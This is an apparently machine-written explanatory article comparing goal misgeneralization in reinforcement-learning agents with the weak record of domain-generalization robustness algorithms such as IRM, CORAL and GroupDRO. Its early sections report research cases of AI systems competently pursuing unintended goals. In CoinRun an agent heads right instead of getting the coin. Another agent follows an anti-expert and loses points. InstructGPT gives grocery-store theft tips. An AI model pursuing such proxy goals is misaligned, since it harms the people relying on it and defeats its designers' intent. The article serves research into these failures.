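# What the weak record of robustness algorithms implies for fixing goal misgeneralization

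## What is goal misgeneralization, and why compare it with robustness in image classifiers?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Two papers published in 2022 named the problem and first demonstrated it, mostly with small agents in simple games. An older, related problem is that image classifiers that do well under one set of conditions often fail under another. Researchers have been inventing training methods to prevent this for more than a decade, but those methods have a poor record. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that ordinary training, done carefully, performs about as well. If the two problems are alike, that record may be a warning about attempts to fix goal misgeneralization.

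### Cows on grass, cows on a beach

To train an image classifier in the ordinary way, researchers collect pictures with correct labels, choose a loss function ℓ that puts a number on each mistake, and adjust the network until the average loss is as low as they can get it. "Empirical risk" is the technical name for that average, so the method goes by empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given n labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), ERM looks for the predictor f with the smallest value of

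(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With enough data, a low training error is a good guide to performance on new pictures, provided they come from the same source as the training pictures. A change of conditions between training and use is called a distribution shift. Data from the changed conditions are called out-of-distribution, and a low training error is very weak evidence of good performance on them.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by labeling green backgrounds as cows and beige ones as camels. If it does, it will likely mislabel a cow on a sandy beach as a camel.

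Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tried this with real photographs and a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Because a few pictures are weak evidence, they also measured the effect with camera traps. These are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, so the background at each site hardly changes. They trained a classifier on images from ten sites in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of new images from those sites and 41.04% of images from nine sites not used in training, although the mix of species was much the same. Newer systems have this weakness too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures,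 on 124 misleading patterns of this sort, and even the best models of that year often gave wrong answers.

The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. One way a learner might tell it from a genuine correlation is to gather data from several sources and keep them separate. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do. The shape of a cow predicts the label equally well in both countries, but the strength of the link to grass differs. ERM pools the two sets and so loses this information.

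Domain generalization is the task of learning from several labelled domains like these to do well on a new one. The learner sees nothing from the new domain during training, not even unlabelled pictures, so, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, every method has to assume that something stays constant across all the domains, old and new. Robustness algorithms are training methods that change the objective, or add a penalty to it, to improve out-of-distribution performance. Those built for domain generalization differ largely in what they assume stays constant.

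### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels. An agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts its policy, its rule for picking actions, so that it collects more reward. CoinRun is a simple platform game for such agents. In each randomly generated level, the agent starts at the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, placed a coin at the right-hand end of every training level. The agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

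In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so the reward could not favour the first over the second. Langosco and colleagues use the term "intended objective" for the reward the designers wrote, and "behavioural objective" for the one the agent appears to optimize. "Go right" is a "proxy goal", an unintended goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended one during training.

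Saying that the agent "pursues" the right-hand end is a hypothesis that needs checking, because an agent that runs right will hit plenty of coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that their standard agent picked up randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, while a script that only moves and jumps to the right did so in 55.50%. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before. The agent might instead be heading for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues tried a wall that it could pass through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept heading right.

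### Lost abilities and badly written rewards

An agent can also fail in a new situation because it can no longer play, which is a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues, in slides for their 2022 conference talk, compare the moved coin with a CoinRun failure of this other kind, in which a change of contrast corrupts what the agent sees and its skills do not carry over.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one setting. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it could learn in training by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around every obstacle and repeatedly lost points, even though it could observe its own past rewards. An agent that stood still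 would usually have scored about zero. The main reason to treat goal misgeneralization as a separate danger is that a competent system with the wrong goal can do more harm than a broken one.

Their definition also requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning or prompting would produce the right behaviour. If the system could not do the task at all, it counts as a capability failure. The definition covers any learning system, not only reinforcement learning, and does not require the system to represent a goal internally or "desire" to reach it.

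Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly written reward, under which an agent scores well for behaviour its designers dislike. In CoinRun the reward is what the designers meant, and the agent scores badly on it. The two problems can be hard to tell apart in practice. Shah and colleagues offer a possible case of goal misgeneralization in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed tips on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned "be informative" from harmless questions, where that goal and the intended one lead to the same answers. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first, so the feedback itself may have favoured the harmful answer, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

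### The formal definition

Armstrong and colleagues give a compact version. Let R be the true reward and R′ some other reward. Let E be the set of training environments and E′ a set of test environments that differ from them. Write π for the agent's policy, π(R) for a policy that maximizes the expected value of R, and π(R′) for one that does the same for R′. The agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is some R′ for which

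on E: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

on E′: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) ≉ π(R)

In training, the agent's behavior is consistent with maximizing either the intended reward R or a proxy R′. After the distribution shift, its behavior is still consistent with maximizing R′ but no longer with maximizing R. In CoinRun, R is 1 for getting the coin, and R′ is 1 for reaching the right-hand end of the level.

Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because a reward that gives 1 for whatever action the agent happens to take makes any behaviour optimal, even that of an agent stuck in a corner. R′ therefore has to be a plausible goal. Langosco and colleagues enforce this by comparing how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward from a list of plausible ones with how likely it would be if it were mechanically following some fixed rule. They count low reward as goal misgeneralization when the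 path is likelier under the first explanation. In a small grid world, where they could compute these probabilities, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and one that got stuck had a probability of 0.0674. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the evidence for real systems consists of behavioural tests like the invisible coin.

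R and R′ also don't have to agree perfectly in training. In another game from the same paper, the agent collects keys and earns reward only for opening chests with them. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was nearly always sensible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A distinguishing situation is one in which the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behaviour. If such situations are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy scores only slightly below the best possible, so training that stops at a nearly optimal policy can produce it.

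### Beyond the first demonstrations

The idea comes from the 2022 experiments, but they provide little evidence of how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show it. Later work is more systematic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 maze agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape. They trained most of the agents on one goal and then another, and tested each agent on 276 unfamiliar pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly coherent, in that one score per object predicted the favourite in about 90% of held-out pairs. Values from the first stage of training also survived the second. This matters for current frontier models because they go through several stages of training, some of which are meant to shape their values.

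In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction between ability and goal to language models. They taught a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions tagged A and refuses those tagged B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A-tagged questions alone then raised accuracy on A from 0.40 to 0.63 and cut accuracy on B from 0.40 to zero. The questions under the two tags were identical, so a loss of ability cannot explain the drop. Because the researchers deliberately trained the two characters into the model, the result shows that this failure can happen in a language model, but not how often it arises naturally.

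### Where the two problems meet, and where they part

The cow classifier and the CoinRun agent have the same basic problem. Two rules fit the training data, the model learns the unintended one, and nobody notices until conditions change. This is called underspecification, which means that the training data fit several rules or goals equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found it in image recognition, medical prediction and language processing. Networks that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, scored similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests that probed for particular weaknesses.

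They distinguish this from an outright conflict in the data. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the image does not show, in which case the most accurate predictor on the training data would have had to use the ink. CoinRun has no such conflict, since "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training data equally well. Yet the agents went right whichever random seed Langosco and colleagues used, so chance does not explain the preference. Something in the network and the training algorithm favors going right, which researchers call an inductive bias.

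Shah and colleagues redescribe spurious correlations as goal misgeneralization. On their reading, a classifier that learned about wolves only from pictures with snow in them has the goal "detect snow". Langosco and colleagues are rightly more careful, because there may be no clear way to tell whether an image classifier, such as the labelling service, failed to see the cow on the beach or saw it and aimed at something else. The distinction is easier to draw in reinforcement learning, where ability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward function.

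A method that improves robustness in the ordinary sense could fail to correct an agent's goal, or make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of the reward. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but it also makes the agent better at planning toward the wrong goal if the reward model is biased.

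Langosco and colleagues themselves, however, proposed that robustness algorithms which look for predictors that stay constant across varied environments might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. This would apply tools from image classification directly to goal misgeneralization, so their record there is relevant. Does that record give reason to expect that changes to the training objective will fail here too? If so, does this apply only to new objectives and penalties, or also to more varied data, different pretraining and methods that act on a network's internal representations? And is the evidence for those other approaches any stronger when they too are compared fairly with ordinary training?

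## How weak is the record of robustness algorithms?

Before 2020, researchers published new robustness algorithms every year, often with better scores than ERM's. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles from the preceding decade and found that nobody could compare the results fairly, because the articles used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Some articles did not explain how the settings were chosen, so the researchers may have tuned their algorithms on the test data.

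### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a software testbed, DomainBed, to rerun the comparison under equal conditions. It contains seven collections of labelled images, each divided into three to six domains. Two collections consist of handwritten digits that differ artificially between domains, by rotation in one and by colour in the other. The other five are more natural. For example, the domains in PACS are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita consists of camera-trap pictures like those that Beery and colleagues used. Each experiment trains a model on all but one of a collection's domains and measures its accuracy on the one left out.

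The published version compares fourteen algorithms, namely ERM and thirteen rivals. Three of the rivals come up repeatedly in later work:

- Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from the paper with the cows and camels, looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every training domain.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to the training domains with the largest errors.
- CORAL pushes the network's features to have the same mean and covariance in every training domain.

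All of these algorithms have settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm, including ERM, 20 random combinations of settings for each hidden domain, and picked the best combination by three different rules. The first rule scores each network on spare pictures from the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and scores the network on that domain. The third uses pictures from the hidden domain itself, which is cheating but gives an idea of how much better choices could help. For the five natural collections, every algorithm started from the same pretrained network, a ResNet-50, and used the same random crops and colour changes. They ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in total.

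When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using spare pictures from the training domains, ERM averaged 66.6% and the best rival, CORAL, averaged 67.5%. No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. They state the one-point limit for all three selection rules, but CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points, 65.0% to 63.2%, when they left out one training domain at a time. Both scores were lower than under the first rule, and CORAL's lead shrank to half a point when they used the hidden domain to choose models.

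Later comparisons, such as the one by Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, usually drop the two digit collections. Averaging DomainBed's original figures over the remaining five gives somewhat wider gaps:

| Algorithm | Accuracy over seven datasets (%) | Accuracy over five datasets (%) | Gap to ERM over five (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.3 | – |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 64.6 | +1.3 |
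| IRM | 65.4 | 61.6 | −1.7 |
| GroupDRO | 64.8 | 60.7 | −2.6 |

CORAL's average lead over ERM is 0.9 points across all seven collections and 1.3 points across the five that aren't digit collections. The averages differ only because CORAL and ERM tie on both digit collections, so the same total lead of 6.3 points is divided by seven in one case and five in the other. Most of IRM's deficit comes from one collection, DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% and ERM scored 40.9%.

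A tie with ERM is weaker evidence for an algorithm than it may seem, because most of the rivals can be set to behave like ERM (with a penalty of strength zero, for example), so a careful search should bring them close to it anyway. Changing the network mattered more than changing the algorithm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM gained 3.7 points when they replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50. The difference in networks may explain some of the earlier enthusiasm, since several older papers had used the smaller network, and a well-tuned ERM on the larger one beat the best published scores on average.

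### What the averages leave out

Robustness algorithms sometimes beat ERM by a wide margin. Robey reports one such case for the coloured digits, where the task is to sort digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. In the two training domains, a red digit has an 80% or 90% chance of belonging to the first class. In the test domain the chance is 10%. The shape of the digit gives the right class 75% of the time in all three domains. ERM relied on colour and scored 27.9% in the test domain. IRM scored 69.7%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey digits, which cannot use colour.

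So at least one algorithm can remove a spurious correlation when the correlation is strong and visibly differs between training domains. But the result is fragile, since IRM scored only 52.5% without a first phase of ordinary training. GroupDRO hardly improved on ERM with or without that phase. Whether an algorithm appears to work can also depend on how researchers choose its settings. In DomainBed, IRM beat ERM on the coloured digits by ten points when researchers chose the settings using the hidden domain, but by only half a point when they used the training domains.

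Averages also hide what happens in the worst domains. An algorithm might leave average performance unchanged and still prevent a disaster in one place, which is the better outcome if errors there are costly. Robey's own method, quantile risk minimization, aims at this directly. Let Rᵉ(f) be the average loss of a classifier f in domain e. For a chosen share α, the method looks for the f with the smallest value of

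q_α(f) = the smallest t for which P(Rᵉ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α

With α = 0.99, the method minimizes the loss that only 1% of domains exceed. It has to estimate the distribution of losses across domains from the training domains.

Robey tested the quantile method on a dataset of molecules with 44,930 training domains and 43,793 test domains. ERM had the lower average loss, 0.051 compared with 0.053 for the quantile method at α = 0.99. But in the worst test domain, ERM's loss was 16.04 and the quantile method's was 7.16, a difference that comparing averages would not reveal.

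The 16.04 could reflect a handful of bad predictions, though, because it is the worst result among nearly 44,000 domains that contain 3.6 molecules on average. At the 99th percentile the losses were 0.49 and 0.46, a much smaller improvement. The method also had little effect on a benchmark with few domains. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that it averaged 77.8% on VLCS, a DomainBed collection with four domains, while ERM averaged 77.5%. On the hardest of the four, it scored 63.7% and GroupDRO 63.4%, so neither of these methods designed for bad cases beat ERM, which scored 64.3%, although the differences are within the noise.

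There is also a theoretical objection to ERM, and a very simple one. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, consider a learner that must choose between two classifiers. Classifier A has an error rate of 0.3 in every domain. Classifier B has an error rate of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the other half. ERM compares the averages:

A: 0.3

B: (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

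It picks B, which does no better than a coin flip in half of the domains. If the aim is an error rate of at most 0.3 everywhere, ERM fails, and more data from the same domains will not help. A learner that minimizes the largest error in any training domain picks A. Dwork and colleagues prove that this min-max version of ERM works in general, provided that some available classifier does well enough in every domain and that the training domains are a random sample of those it will meet. With n training domains, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains in which its error exceeds the target is at most of order

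(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

where d measures how freely the available classifiers can do well in some domains while doing badly in others.

This proof shows that ERM can be the wrong method, but it has little bearing on DomainBed. The bound falls as the number of domains grows, and adding pictures from the same domains is no substitute. DomainBed has between two and five training domains per experiment, and with so few the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The poor scores of worst-domain methods there therefore don't show whether these methods would work well with hundreds of domains.

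ERM has a further provable weakness when the correct label depends on the domain. For example, two annotators may disagree about whether the same sentence is offensive, and a classifier that sees only the sentence cannot match both labels. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the best possible classifier that sees only the sentence with the best one that also receives information about the domain, such as the annotator's age. The domain information reduces the error rate by at most the probability that the two classifiers disagree. It does reduce the error rate whenever they disagree on cases where one label is the most likely given that information. The standard image collections offer little room for such a gain, since a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch. The gain also requires domain information at test time, which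 a new penalty on a classifier that sees only the sentence would not supply.

### Better baselines and pretrained networks

DomainBed remains in use. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (September 2026) applies it to ERM, CORAL, IRM, GroupDRO and a fifth algorithm in 540 training runs. DomainBed scores have risen a good deal since 2020, which raises the question of what caused the increase.

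One answer is that researchers had still not tuned ERM enough. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) kept the ordinary objective but improved nearly everything else about training. DomainBed stops training after a fixed number of steps, while *ERM++* trained until accuracy on held-out images stopped rising, then trained again with those images included. It also started from better pretrained weights, trained the new final layer by itself before training the rest of the network, and averaged the network's weights during training.

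With a ResNet-50, this raised ERM's five-dataset average from 64.2% to 68.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best earlier combination of methods. The 64.2% comes from a better ERM run than DomainBed's, which scored 63.3%, and is only 0.3 points below CORAL's 64.5%. With a vision transformer, a larger and more modern network, ERM rose from 61.1% to 78.6%, level with the best specialized methods.

ERM++ started from stronger pretrained weights than most of those methods did, which may explain part of its lead. Teterwak and colleagues ran a fairer test by adding a specialized method to ERM++. They used MIRO, which penalizes the network for losing information contained in the pretrained network's features. The average rose by half a point to 69.4%, with gains on two datasets and losses on three. MIRO had improved plain ERM by 1.7 points on the ResNet-50 and 12.6 on the vision transformer.

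MIRO is a robustness algorithm in the sense used here, and 12.6 points is far more than the one point in DomainBed. But its penalty keeps the network's features close to those it learned in pretraining, whereas the penalties in IRM and CORAL compare the training domains with each other. Much of MIRO's benefit can also be had without a new objective, by using better starting weights and weight averaging.

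The same group then asked whether such methods learn anything new from the training domains. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used a network pretrained on 400 million images with captions. Such a network turns images and texts into lists of numbers (vectors), and training brings an image's vector close to that of its caption. Before any further training, they measured how close each test image I was to a text T naming its correct label:

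score(I, T) = ⟨v(I), v(T)⟩ / (‖v(I)‖ ‖v(T)‖)

A high score means that pretraining had already taught the network to connect this picture with this label. They threw out scores below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contained the label as written text. They split the rest at 0.21, fine-tuned the network by each method on the full training domains, and tested it on the two groups separately. Average accuracy over the five datasets was as follows:

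| Method | Pictures that pretraining covers well (%) | Pictures that it covers poorly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, the best single method, also keeps the network close to its pretrained state. It does this by averaging the old and new weights and using the pretrained text vectors in its loss.

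The first two rows show that ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) made the network almost eight points worse on well-covered pictures than leaving it alone. MIRO and CLIPood therefore do better than ERM partly because they avoid this damage. They do more than that, since CLIPood also beats the untouched network by nine points on poorly covered pictures. Yet it remains almost 19 points below a network trained on the test domain. On poorly covered camera-trap pictures, the gap is 63 points (19.9% compared with 83.2%). CORAL, which does try to make the training domains look alike, scores slightly below ERM in both groups.

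The results call for some caution because the threshold of 0.21 is somewhat subjective, as Teterwak and colleagues acknowledge. They also used the settings that each method's inventors recommended, whereas DomainBed gives every method an equal search over settings. Neither choice seems likely to account for gaps of ten points or more.

### Sound, video and machine faults

The most recent large comparison goes beyond still images. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026), Dong, Li and colleagues published a benchmark for systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It covers six datasets and three tasks: recognizing actions, diagnosing faults in motors, and judging the sentiment of speakers. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialized methods. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives,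 then chose among these settings using data set aside from the training domains.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialized methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. That fits the sentiment task, where the best method, MOOSA, scored 66.60% and ERM scored 65.63%. But it understates the improvement on the motor task, where MOOSA scored 78.23% and ERM scored 69.90%. No method came first on every task. MBCD did best at recognizing kitchen actions from video and sound but came last on the motor task, slightly behind ERM.

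Their tables also contain more favourable results. In all ten comparisons with several training domains, MOOSA had a higher average accuracy than ERM, by 1.0 to 8.3 points, and so did JAT, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. JAT resembles the older robustness algorithms because it penalizes features that reveal which domain an example came from. MOOSA mostly adds extra training tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another. Eight of the ten comparisons reuse the same two datasets, and singling out these two methods after seeing the scores overstates their advantage. Even so, beating ERM in all ten comparisons is some evidence of a real, mostly modest gain, and it counts against the view that ERM always matches other methods when the comparison is fair.

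### The claim that the record supports

Methods that push a network to treat its training domains alike have gained at most one or two points of average accuracy over well-tuned ERM on image benchmarks with three to six domains, and some have lost more than that. Larger gains on those benchmarks have come mainly from preserving what a network learned in pretraining. There is too little evidence on worst-case performance, or on training with hundreds of domains, to draw a conclusion either way. These results also don't prove that no algorithm can work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that nobody can rigorously prove a broad claim like "algorithm X does not outperform ERM", because every such result holds only for the setting tested.

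## Why do robustness algorithms fail?

A forecast about learned goals must consider why these algorithms fail as well as how they score. If the training data lack some information, no new objective can extract it, but if a large network drives a penalty to zero, stronger regularization may be enough. There is evidence for both explanations and for two others, and several can apply to the same failure.

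### Rules that fit equally well

Suppose that every cow in every training domain stands on grass and no camel does. "Has the shape of a cow" and "has a green background" then give the same answer for every training picture. Let f and g be two networks that follow these two rules and produce identical outputs on all the training pictures. Writing Rᵉ for the average loss in domain e, we have

Rᵉ(f) = Rᵉ(g) for every training domain e

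The two networks therefore have the same average loss, worst-domain loss and variation in loss between domains, so any objective built from these quantities gives them the same score.

Breaking the tie requires an assumption that does not come from the data. CORAL, for example, penalises differences in the network's features across domains. Two networks can reach the same answers through different features, so the penalty may favour one of them. Whether it favours the right one depends on whether the features that matter have the same distribution in every domain.

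Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, work out which assumptions would be enough. In their model, a causal factor such as shape determines the label, and an environmental factor such as background merely correlates with it. The training domains together show every value of the causal factor. A classifier that is optimal in all the training domains is then optimal in new ones too if any of these conditions holds:

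- Its features depend only on the causal factor.
- The training domains contain every combination of causal and environmental factors.
- It stays optimal when the training pictures undergo every transformation that leaves the causal factor alone.

Most robustness algorithms aim to meet one of these conditions, but with only a few training domains, nobody can check whether a network meets it. Even choosing transformations requires knowledge of the task, since changing the colours in a photograph may change the correct label for a traffic light but not for a dog.

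A wrong assumption can make the network worse. Suppose cows make up 50% of the pictures in one domain and 90% in another, and a penalty forces the features to have the same distribution in both. The classifier must then label the same share p of pictures as cows in each domain. Its error rate is at least |p − 0.5| in the first and |p − 0.9| in the second, so the two error rates add to at least 0.4. Vuong and colleagues use a general version of this bound to explain why methods that align features can lose accuracy even on their training domains.

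They also tested a penalty that pushes the network to discard as much information about each picture as possible. Raising the penalty's strength from 1 to 100 cut accuracy from 82.6% to 44.1% when sketches were the hidden domain, but hardly changed it when photographs were (97.7% and 97.5%). Sketches contain less information about the label than photographs do, so a network that has discarded all but the easiest cues has little information left for classifying them.

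This diagnosis is more convincing than its remedy. Vuong and colleagues propose aligning features only among pictures for which the network predicts similar label probabilities, which avoids the conflict over label shares. Their method averaged 64.6% on the five natural DomainBed collections, 1.3 points above ERM, which is the same lead CORAL had in 2020.

The coloured digits, on which IRM does so well, are different because colour predicts the label better in one training domain than in the other, which is evidence against the spurious rule. In the original experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, IRM scored 70.8% on the training domains, compared with 87.4% for ERM, because IRM learned not to rely on colour.

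In ordinary image collections, one classifier can do well in every domain. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is why ERM is hard to beat there.

### Too few domains

A spurious correlation may vary between domains and still survive if there are too few domains to expose it. The theory of IRM makes this precise. In its ideal form, IRM looks for a feature extractor Φ and a classifier w that

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

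subject to: w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every training domain e

The sum is the ordinary training loss, and the constraint is meant to remove spurious features. If grass is a stronger sign of a cow in one country than in another, the best classifier for the first country relies on grass more. No single w is then best in both countries unless Φ leaves grass out.

Checking this constraint means solving one optimization problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

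minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. The first term is again the ordinary loss. The gradient in the second term measures how quickly the loss in domain e would change if all predictions became slightly more or less extreme. If it is zero in every domain, a small rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them. λ controls the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

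In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed that, because of this shortcut, the practical version of IRM can miss stable relationships even in very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated IRM, and can then do worse than ERM in new domains. They also found it extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) assumes unlimited data from each of E training domains, to set sampling problems aside. The label y is +1 or −1. Some features have the same relationship to y in every domain, while k others, called environmental features, have one that varies. In domain e, the environmental features are normally distributed with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ², and both μₑ and σₑ can change between domains. The network's input is a mixture of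 all the features.

If the mixture is linear, the best classifier that uses only the stable features is the optimum of the IRM objective if and only if

E > k

In other words, there must be more training domains than environmental features. To see why, consider a weighted blend p·z of the environmental features z, where p has length 1. In domain e the blend has mean y(p·μₑ) and variance σₑ², and the best weight for a classifier to put on it is 2(p·μₑ)/σₑ². The blend satisfies IRM's constraint if this weight is the same in every training domain:

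(p·μₑ)/σₑ² = c for every e

This is a set of E linear equations, one per training domain, in the k entries of p. When E is at most k and the means are linearly independent, the equations have a solution with nonzero c. This solution gives a spurious feature that looks perfectly stable in training. The feature also lowers the training loss, so using it improves the IRM objective. Once E exceeds k, there is generally no such solution.

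DomainBed's experiments have two to five training domains, and photographs surely have more than five background features that can vary. The coloured digits have two training domains and one spurious feature, so they meet the threshold, if a linear model applies to them at all.

Arjovsky and colleagues had a guarantee for the linear case, with a stricter requirement on the number of domains, but could not extend it to nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues show what can go wrong in the nonlinear case by constructing a bad predictor. They place a ball around the mean of each training domain, in the space of environmental features. The predictor ignores the environmental features inside the balls and uses them exactly as ERM does outside. When there are many environmental features, almost all training examples fall inside the balls, so the penalty is close to zero and the predictor looks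 invariant. In a test domain far enough from all the training domains, almost all examples fall outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental features in that domain point to the wrong label strongly enough, its error rate is at least about 97.5%.

The construction proves that a predictor can have a low IRM loss and still fail far from the training domains, but not that ordinary training would find such a predictor. Still, it means IRM offers little in this setting, because ERM should also do well if the training domains cover the range of possible conditions.

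More recent results agree. Vuong and colleagues find nothing wrong with IRM's aim, but conclude that it brings no significant advantage when there are few training domains. They also report that SWAD, a method that averages a network's weights over the course of training, reached an average accuracy of 66.9% on the five natural collections, and that adding IRM lowered this to 65.4%. Nearly all of the drop came from DomainNet, where IRM had also done badly in the original DomainBed comparison.

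### Penalties that vanish

Large networks can often fit their training data perfectly, and then many objectives stop being different from each other. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, shows this most clearly. It divides the training data into groups and looks for the network parameters θ that minimize the loss in the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of (average loss of θ on group g)

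If the network labels every training example correctly and with near certainty, the loss is close to zero in every group. The average loss, which ERM minimizes, and the maximum group loss, which GroupDRO minimizes, are then both close to zero, so the network is nearly optimal for both methods. IRM's penalty also nearly vanishes, because it depends on the gradient of each domain's loss with respect to the scale of the predictions, and rescaling them can hardly lower a loss that is already almost zero.

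*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this on three datasets with known spurious correlations. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA the task is to recognize blond hair, and 1,387 of 162,770 training faces belong to blond men. In MultiNLI the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are much more common in contradictions. Each group is a combination of a label and a spurious attribute, such as "waterbird on land".

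They trained networks in the standard way until the networks fitted the training data. They then tried to prevent a perfect fit, either by penalizing large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual or by stopping training early. The table gives accuracy on test examples from the worst group.

| Dataset | Training | ERM (%) | GroupDRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
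| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, GroupDRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI, as the argument predicts. But it gained 17 points on Waterbirds, even though the ERM and GroupDRO networks both fitted the training data perfectly, so the argument doesn't fully explain the results. When a network can no longer fit all the training data, it has to make mistakes on some of it. ERM makes them in the rare groups, which barely affect the average loss, and GroupDRO does not.

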